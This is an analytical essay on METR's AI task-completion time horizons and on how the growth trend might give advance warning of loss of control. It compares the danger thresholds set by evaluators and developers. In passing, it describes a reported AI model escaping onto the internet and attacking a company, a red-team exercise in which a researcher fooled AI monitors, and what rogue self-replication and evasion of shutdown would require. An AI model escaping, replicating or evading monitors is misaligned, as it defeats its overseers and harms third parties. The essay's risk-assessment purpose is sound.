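# Which AI task horizons would mark dangerous autonomy, and how much warning the trend gives

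## What a task horizon measures

The task-completion time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in units of human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. An agent is a language model plus a "scaffold", the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and work through many steps without help. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached a horizon of about a working week.

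The steep rise between those two models has made METR's chart a reference point for forecasters. It has also drawn people who worry that agents will eventually manage projects long enough to put the agents beyond human control, and who see the chart as a possible source of warning. Whether it can provide that warning depends on what its vertical axis measures, which readers have often misunderstood.

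### From timed tasks to a curve

Measuring a task horizon starts with timing how long people take to complete a set of tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

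METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Where METR could not get a usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians of METR's later set of 228 tasks, puts the share of such tasks at 29%. METR excludes failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, estimates that counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles, changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, so the rate of growth is better supported than any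 single horizon value.

Next the agents attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions as the people. METR now makes six independent runs per task. Each run ends as a success or a failure: where a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, and where an agent has plainly cheated the scorer, human reviewers mark the run as failed. Each agent thus ends up with a scatter of successes and failures along an axis of human time, dense with successes at the short end and with failures at the long end. METR fits a logistic curve through it:

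p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b (log₂ t − log₂ h₅₀)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. The unknowns are the 50% time horizon h₅₀, which is the value of t at which the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, and b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means choosing the h₅₀ and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task that has many similar tasks in the suite.

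The formula uses the logarithm of human time because the tasks range from about a second to about thirty hours. This assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relation from the data, and found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are scarcely harder for AI systems than shorter ones. On their reading, a model's horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line, so the assumption is fairly reasonable for long tasks. They also note that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a finding rather than a product of the formula.

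### Reading one model's horizon

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 162 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. These two horizons determine b. For p(t) to be 0.8, the exponential term must equal one quarter, so b × log₂(162/30) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Since log₂(5.4) is 2.43, b is about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. The predicted chance of success is 69% on a one-hour task and 29% on an eight-hour one.

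Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours. By the same convention, a day is 8 hours, a week is 40, and a year is about 2,000.

| Human working time | Hours | Doublings above one day | Predicted success of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 | 0 | 29% |
| Week | 40 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Month | 167 | 4.4 | 3% |
| Year | about 2,000 | 8.0 | 0.4% |

Only the first row is based on actual tasks. The others extrapolate the formula beyond the longest task in the suite. The third column matters more for what follows. A working year is 250 times as long as a working day, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate grows from one to the other in only about eight doublings.

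A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% and 50% horizons are not separate measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. The 80% horizon, which is four to six times shorter in the data of Kwa and colleagues, may seem more natural for dangerous uses, since an agent that fails half the time would be too unreliable for them. But the curve cannot bend independently at its top and bottom, so a model that improves only on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can fall. One of the paper's main authors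 explains this in a later note for METR and adds that measuring 99% horizons would require far larger test suites, with around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. Putting 99% into the formula for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure is not credible.

### What the hours do and do not stand for

A task horizon measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that has run unattended for three days has not necessarily shown a three-day horizon, because it may have spent that time on something a person would do in an afternoon.

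A series of short tasks does not count as a long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them all in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way. Debugging a complicated system is typical, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The horizon measures how long a task of this kind an AI can complete. It does not measure how much an organisation or a group of agents could do with thousands of copies working in parallel.

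An agent's horizon also depends on the type of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a week-long horizon on software tasks might therefore have a horizon of about half an hour on these visual tasks. If a dangerous project needs both kinds of work, the weaker skill may determine whether the agent can complete it.

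METR's task horizons are based on how long tasks take low-context workers, meaning skilled people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by timing repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. A repair that takes a maintainer one hour can therefore count as a 5- to 18-hour task on METR's scale. If that ratio holds for other work, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to roughly two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the project, though the ratio comes from a small set of tasks.

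Figures from inside a laboratory are at least compatible with that range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes data of this kind as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of a laboratory researcher's day. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from a real weakness of the agents and how much from a different human baseline. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, the contractor effect alone could explain much of the gap.

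The rest would come from the tidiness of the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that Kwa and colleagues themselves acknowledge, including automatic scoring, the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with, and the lack of penalties for mistakes. His conclusion that the benchmark is evidence of almost nothing about large-scale automation or existential risk goes too far, because Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that agents did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar pace. Even the messy tasks had automatic scorers, though, so this answers only part of his objection.

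A fuller answer needs tasks that require judgement, which METR has begun to add. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new material includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful.

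A horizon of X hours therefore doesn't mean that an AI can be trusted with every job shorter than X hours. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Similarly, anyone judging danger shouldn't assume that a malicious or misdirected agent would succeed at every task shorter than its horizon, since it may get only one attempt.

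### Loss of control and the two routes to it

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and people can no longer reliably stop or correct them. METR's wording varies. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents the testing of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing the risk of "catastrophic loss of control", while its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refers to "AI takeover risk". In that evaluation, METR names two capabilities as precursors and reasons that if AI systems have neither, the overall risk of takeover is probably low.

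One precursor is AI R&D acceleration, the use of AI to speed up AI development. METR sets its threshold at the point where AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors at a growing pace. At ten times the speed, a year of research takes about five weeks. METR worries that the result could cause or worsen many other dangers if someone stole it or handled it carelessly. A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach while people still have to check and understand the code an AI writes. If checking takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write the code, the gain on that work stays below tenfold however fast the AI is. METR therefore expects a tenfold speed-up to require engineering that runs almost without supervision.

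This quantity is easy to confuse with others that sound like it. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Employees with access to the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. The figure of 1.9 is the better indication of the pace of the whole research programme. The figure of 12 is past METR's line if taken literally, but it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people's sense of their own output is a weak guide to that pace. Outsiders can't properly check either figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community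 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The other precursor, rogue replication, is the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to run copies of themselves outside human control, and to evade attempts to shut them down. An agent that rents computers under a false identity, for example, has to contend with fraud investigators and the police, and METR expects it to need far more reliability than a benchmark requires. METR also allows for paths that involve neither precursor, such as an agent inside an AI company sabotaging the company's safety measures.

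### From a horizon to a warning

Both precursors involve long, connected work, so we can ask what time horizon an agent would need for them. We call this the danger horizon, the time horizon at which an agent could cause, or decisively help cause, a specific loss-of-control outcome. To compare it with METR's curve, we have to state it for a given kind of work and at a success rate of 50% or 80%.

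The remaining steps are arithmetic, although every input is open to dispute. If the best current agent has horizon h, the danger horizon is H, and the doubling time D stays constant, then

time to crossing = D × log₂(H / h)

and adding this to the date on which the current agent came into existence gives the crossing date. Nobody outside the developer learns of the agent's horizon on that day, however. A measurement lag passes between a model's first existence or use and the publication of its horizon, and it comes off the available time. What remains is the lead time, which runs from a published, credible warning to the crossing date. Against it stands the response time, the period that a company, a government or an international body takes to get from a warning to a working countermeasure.

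As an invented example, suppose the current horizon is 10 hours, the danger horizon is 160 hours and the doubling time is four months. The danger horizon is 16 times the current one, or four doublings away, so the crossing comes 16 months after the current agent first existed. A measurement lag of three months reduces the lead time to 13 months. If the countermeasure takes 18 months to put in place, it arrives five months after the crossing.

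## Danger levels that evaluators and developers have already set

Two organisations have published danger thresholds in hours of human work, which can go directly into the formula for the crossing date. METR set its thresholds in 2025, when it judged how far OpenAI's agents were from rogue replication and from a tenfold research speed-up. Anthropic had earlier set a checkpoint for its own models. Most other thresholds, including those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted since, describe an outcome, usually how much AI speeds up AI research. These must be converted into hours before they can be used in the formula, and there is no agreed way to do that.

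### METR's 20 hours

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that "incremental development" was very unlikely to bring about either precursor. It defined an increment as a gain no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. This was close to circular, because the forecast covered only models that turned out not to have improved much. Three months later, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR acknowledged the problem and instead estimated how capable OpenAI's agents could become within six months.

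METR estimated that the 50% horizon would be below 20 hours, provided that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend. Its main worst-case projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and the 20-hour figure allowed for other ways of extrapolating. METR then argued that even an agent with a 20-hour horizon would fall short of both precursors.

The argument starts from the premise that such an agent would still fail more than half the time at projects that take a software engineer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language-model service that keeps running when hardware fails. METR expected the agent's 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, or roughly five hours. METR also had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it attempt two projects of this size: a program that tells people when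 and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. All five attempts at each project failed.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would fall far short of the nearly unsupervised engineering that METR thinks a tenfold speed-up in AI research requires. If agents attempt all of a researcher's work and succeed on a share p of it, the researcher still has to do 1 − p. The speed-up is then at most 1/(1 − p), assuming that checking takes no time and the researcher redoes the failures at normal speed. That is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. On METR's logistic curve, an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon has a 90% horizon that is one ninth of its 50% horizon. The 20-hour agent would therefore reach 90% only on tasks of up to about 2 hours 13 minutes. Retries would help where failures are easy to spot, but not on tasks an agent never manages, and GPT-5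 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon.

Rogue replication also needs reliability, in its case because people are trying to stop it. If an agent has to get past ten obstacles in a row, an 80% chance at each gives it about an 11% chance of clearing all ten, while a 98% chance at each gives it about an 82% chance. METR doesn't put numbers on this, but it expects replication to require much more complex operations than its benchmark contains. Reliability matters less if many copies can try, because one survivor in a hundred might be enough, unless the other 99 alert the defenders.

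METR also treated benchmark results as a rough ceiling on what agents can do in practice. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools even on short tasks, although agents already had horizons of about an hour. Based on all this, METR judged the risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents over the next six months to be very low.

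The argument was reasonable for November 2025, but this last allowance, which relied on experience with agents up to GPT-5, is now harder to defend. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability in July 2026, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Breaking into a company is much easier than surviving for months while people hunt for you, but after this incident nobody can assume that agents do well only on tidy benchmarks.

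The headline estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes also overstates the room below 20 hours. When METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs as successes and removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered this still far from concerning, but the top of the interval is close to 20 hours even before any extrapolation.

METR's tests also could not have measured a 20-hour horizon with any confidence. To estimate the longest horizon the tests could measure, METR built a composite agent that matched the best result of any agent on every task. Even this composite had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

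METR's 20-hour level is a lower limit on the danger horizon, not an estimate of it, because METR described this level as "still below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk through the two precursors. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, frontier agents have passed that limit. METR's reassurance then no longer applies, but this doesn't show that agents have become dangerous, because METR's argument is equally compatible with a danger horizon of 40 hours and one of 4,000.

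### Anthropic's checkpoint of 2 to 8 hours

Anthropic's figure was lower. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) gives the benchmark for the company's early autonomy tests as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". This was a checkpoint on the way to more serious capabilities, so reaching it called for closer attention but did not imply that a model could escape control.

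The phrase doesn't specify how often the model has to succeed. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, just inside the range, but METR put its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore at the checkpoint in August 2025 if 50% success is enough, but more than two doublings short if 80% is required. The two ends of the range are also two doublings apart, or eight months if horizons double every four months. And a task that takes an expert two hours could be much longer on METR's scale if the expert already knows the project.

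Anthropic later began defining its threshold by what AI could do for research. In March 2025 it divided its AI R&D threshold into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with a new version.

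### Thresholds for the pace of research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.

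Doubling here means getting two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. The February 2026 wording could be read either way, and Anthropic corrected it in April.

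The doubled rate has to exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

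The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

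Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets similar levels. One applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

| Line | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, former checkpoint | Length of task for an expert | 2 to 8 hours |
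| METR, November 2025 | 50% time horizon | Below 20 hours: too low for either precursor |
| METR, AI R&D precursor | Speed of AI researchers | More than 10 times |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time to produce a new model generation | One fifth of the 2024 time |
| Anthropic, current threshold | Rate of progress in AI capabilities | 2 times the rate without AI's help |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Rate of AI progress | Substantially above past rates |

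The numbers in the last column aren't all comparable, because METR's factor of 10 refers to how fast researchers work, while Anthropic's factor of 2 and OpenAI's factor of 5 refer to how fast models improve. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity when its models were improving at a 1.9-fold pace, which weakly suggests that METR's and Anthropic's thresholds could be quite close together. OpenAI's Critical level is clearly further away than Anthropic's threshold.

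Rogue replication gets much less attention in these policies. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists a model's ability to replicate itself or prevent a shutdown among OpenAI's new "research" categories. OpenAI uses these for risks that it doesn't yet understand well or can't test properly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. AI self-improvement is one of the "tracked" categories. OpenAI has since included loss of control among the risk tiers of its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. METR's 20 hours is still one of the few figures anyone has offered for rogue replication.

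### Why developers avoid hours

Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its experience with its original policy supports this. The policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and within about a year Anthropic had switched to tasks it considered better. Under one reading of the policy, Anthropic also had to amend the text, so switching tasks without doing so was a possible breach.

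Long tasks are also scarce. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly take contractors eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. A company with a 100-hour threshold in its policy at that point could not have tested for it.

Another, better reason is that hours are only a proxy. People worry that AI will accelerate AI research, and a company can try to measure that acceleration directly. Agents might cross a threshold in hours while still lacking the judgement to choose good experiments. Thousands of agents doing short tasks might also accelerate research without any of them crossing the threshold.

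When developers measure the outcome directly, the evidence tends to arrive late. Anthropic's statements to investors in autumn 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, illustrate this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the same passage. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

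As Zinner points out, these two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole research programme. Including expectations in the definition was sensible, because a company that waits for benchmark results learns about research it has already done. But this makes the threshold depend on a forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. An outcome was supposed to be a better threshold than a time horizon because people could observe it directly, and much of that advantage disappears if a company has to forecast the outcome.

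Observation also left it unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded 2 overall. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who by November thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

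They could hardly have agreed. The Indian Express gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's later estimate of 1.9, which includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2. To be sure whether it had crossed the threshold, a company would need a much larger acceleration or many more months of data, and the acceleration would continue while it collected that data.

Outsiders are in a worse position still, because each company holds the best evidence about its own research pace. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study by arguing that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern is fair, but withholding the details means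 the public must largely trust others about whether this threshold has been crossed.

OpenAI has a similar problem. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It adds that OpenAI never defines how a superhuman research scientist would differ from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed the line. This would help with conflicts of interest, but those bodies would still need a definition they could apply.

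Even after the July 2026 attack, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, Fortune reports. Wildeford thought that if an escape and an attack on another company didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. One possible reply was that the level might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system.

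A time horizon also has wide error bars, but an outside group can measure it for any model it can run, without seeing the developer's research data. It also places a model on a scale well before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic seems to see the value of this, since it writes in its policy that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might make sense, with less demanding safeguards attached. A time horizon could serve as one of these thresholds, provided that people treated it as a reason to look more closely and judged the danger separately.

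### What METR now relies on

Even in November 2025, METR's argument could not rest on a time horizon alone. METR asked OpenAI to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a way that would encourage the model to hide relevant information, and that the model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them independently. Without them, a low score would not have ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, or that it was well placed to do damage with the abilities it had.

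In 2026 METR worked more on questions of this kind. In one exercise, described in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher played the part of an AI model and tried to evade the systems that monitor such models. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find evading monitors very hard. The exercise addresses sabotage inside an AI company, a route to takeover that METR's 20-hour argument had largely set aside.

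METR has also begun to review the developers' own risk assessments. The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much more access, including interviews and data on unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted it far more heavily.

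This work produces a judgment in words. METR agreed with Anthropic, for example, that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July 2026 were "low". Such a judgment can reflect monitoring, access and a model's apparent intentions, which a time horizon doesn't cover, so it is probably better for deciding whether an existing model is safe. It is much less useful for advance warning, because nobody can extrapolate from "low" to estimate when models will become dangerous.

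## Deriving a danger horizon from the length of human projects

METR's 20 hours gives a floor for the danger horizon. To estimate the danger horizon itself, we can start from a feared outcome and ask how much human work it would take. The method has five steps:

1. Name the outcome, and state whether people would still be helping.
2. List the projects that the outcome requires.
3. Find how many hours skilled people spend on each.
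4. Take the longest stretch of work that nobody can split among separate workers.
5. Adjust those hours for how well the agent must know the project beforehand and how reliably it must succeed.

The fourth step follows from the reason for measuring task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. A long project made up of separate two-hour jobs therefore needs only a two-hour horizon and someone to assign the jobs.

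For the reliability part of the fifth step there is a convenient formula. If an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as METR assumed for its 20-hour agent, the logistic curve reduces to p = h / (h + t), where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and p is the chance of success. Solving for h gives the 50% horizon that an agent needs:

h = t × p / (1 − p)

For a 10-hour task, an agent needs a horizon of 10 hours to succeed half the time, 40 hours to succeed 80% of the time and 90 hours to succeed 90% of the time. If one success in five is enough, the agent needs a horizon of only 2.5 hours.

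### Ngo's t-AGI and METR's month

Before METR drew its chart, people were already rating AI against the time humans spend on tasks. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a scale instead of a single threshold. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI would beat them at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-day AGI would beat them at developing an app or running a scientific experiment, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup, supervising a large project or writing an operating system.

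Ngo expected length to matter because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. The longer a language model works on a task, the further it gets from the situations it saw in training. Long tasks also take more computing power and real time to train on, so developers can gather less data from them.

Ngo's scale ends at one year, where an AI would beat experts at "basically everything". Some projects take longer, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, but he thinks people can almost always break them into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. However, a research project that looks easy to split in hindsight may have been impossible to split when it began. Mathematicians could divide up the proof of Fermat's last theorem only once somebody knew which smaller results would together prove it, and working that out was a large part of the achievement.

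A one-month AGI is also much more capable than an agent with a one-month time horizon, because the AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking, while the agent only has to succeed at half of a set of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues make this distinction, but they add that an AI with a one-month horizon on software might be generally capable too.

They wanted to forecast when AI might be able to produce great economic value or take catastrophic actions on its own, and they chose one month as the target for two reasons. Ngo had listed what a one-month AGI could do, and new employees become useful after roughly a month. An AI that can stay on track that long might learn its way around an organisation as a new employee does, and then do work that requires inside knowledge. This argument is loose, because the source they cite says onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to more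 than a year.

Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that an AI capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society and might be able to cause catastrophic harm. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research earlier, once horizons reached "tens of hours". METR's 20-hour floor is about three doublings below a one-month horizon.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a much longer horizon. Its forecasts centre on an "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used to require a three-year horizon for this, but reduced it to one year in April 2026. One year is still 12 times METR's one month. Part of the difference may be an allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam, who criticises the group's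 forecasts, acknowledges that it expected this gap to be large. But nobody has measured how large the allowance should be, and cutting the horizon by two-thirds in one revision suggests that it is mostly a matter of judgement.

### A network intrusion

Breaking into a company is the easiest of our cases to estimate because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has already laid out the whole job. On its practice network, or "range", an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The steps average less than 40 minutes each, but later ones depend on access and information from earlier ones, so we should count the 20 hours as one piece of work.

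If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need a 97.9% chance of success at each step to finish the range half the time, and 99.3% to finish it four times out of five. A real attacker, though, can usually retry a failed step.

The danger horizon for this 20-hour intrusion depends heavily on how much failure the attacker can tolerate. The formula gives a horizon of 20 hours for an attacker who needs to succeed half the time, and 80 hours for one who needs to succeed 80% of the time. If the attacker can try ten companies and needs only one break-in, a 20% chance at each company gives an 89% chance of at least one success. A 20% chance requires a horizon of only 5 hours, a sixteenth of the 80 hours needed for 80% reliability.

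The calculation for ten companies assumes that the attempts are independent. GPT-5 tended to succeed on all its attempts at a task or fail on all of them, so ten attempts on one network would probably help much less than ten attempts on different networks. A cyber range is also easier to attack than a company whose staff notice the intruder and respond.

For this outcome, we have a real case as well as estimates. An OpenAI model attacked another company in July 2026, so the danger horizon for at least some intrusions can't be longer than the horizons frontier agents had by then. An agent that wanted to steal computing power or copy itself elsewhere would probably need to carry out an intrusion, though an intrusion isn't in itself a loss of control.

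### Self-replication

For rogue replication, an agent has to get money, rent or steal computers, copy its own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) and keep the copies running. Most tests, including AISI's RepliBench, cover these components separately. RepliBench's tests can show that an agent lacks a necessary skill, but passing them is weaker evidence that an agent could do everything in sequence while others try to stop it.

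In 2023 Ngo already expected AI systems to master the components at different times. He thought it more likely than not that, by the end of 2025, they would pass the replication tests that the Alignment Research Center had used on GPT-4. (The team behind those tests later became METR.) But he did not expect these systems to be able to copy themselves out of secure servers or avoid detection by cloud companies looking for them.

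The technical setup for a replicating agent has a definite length. It is close to METR's example of a robust language-model service, which METR puts at more than 20 hours. Survival is open-ended, so we can treat it either as one project lasting months or years or as a series of short emergencies.

Suppose we derive the horizon from emergencies that will shut the agent down unless it responds well, such as a bank freezing its account. One happens each week, and a good response would take a person four hours. To have an even chance of lasting a year, a single agent must handle 98.7% of these emergencies. By the formula, it then needs a 50% horizon of about 300 hours, or nearly two work-months. The curve is not trustworthy at such high success rates, but the result suggests that the danger horizon can be far longer than any of the tasks involved.

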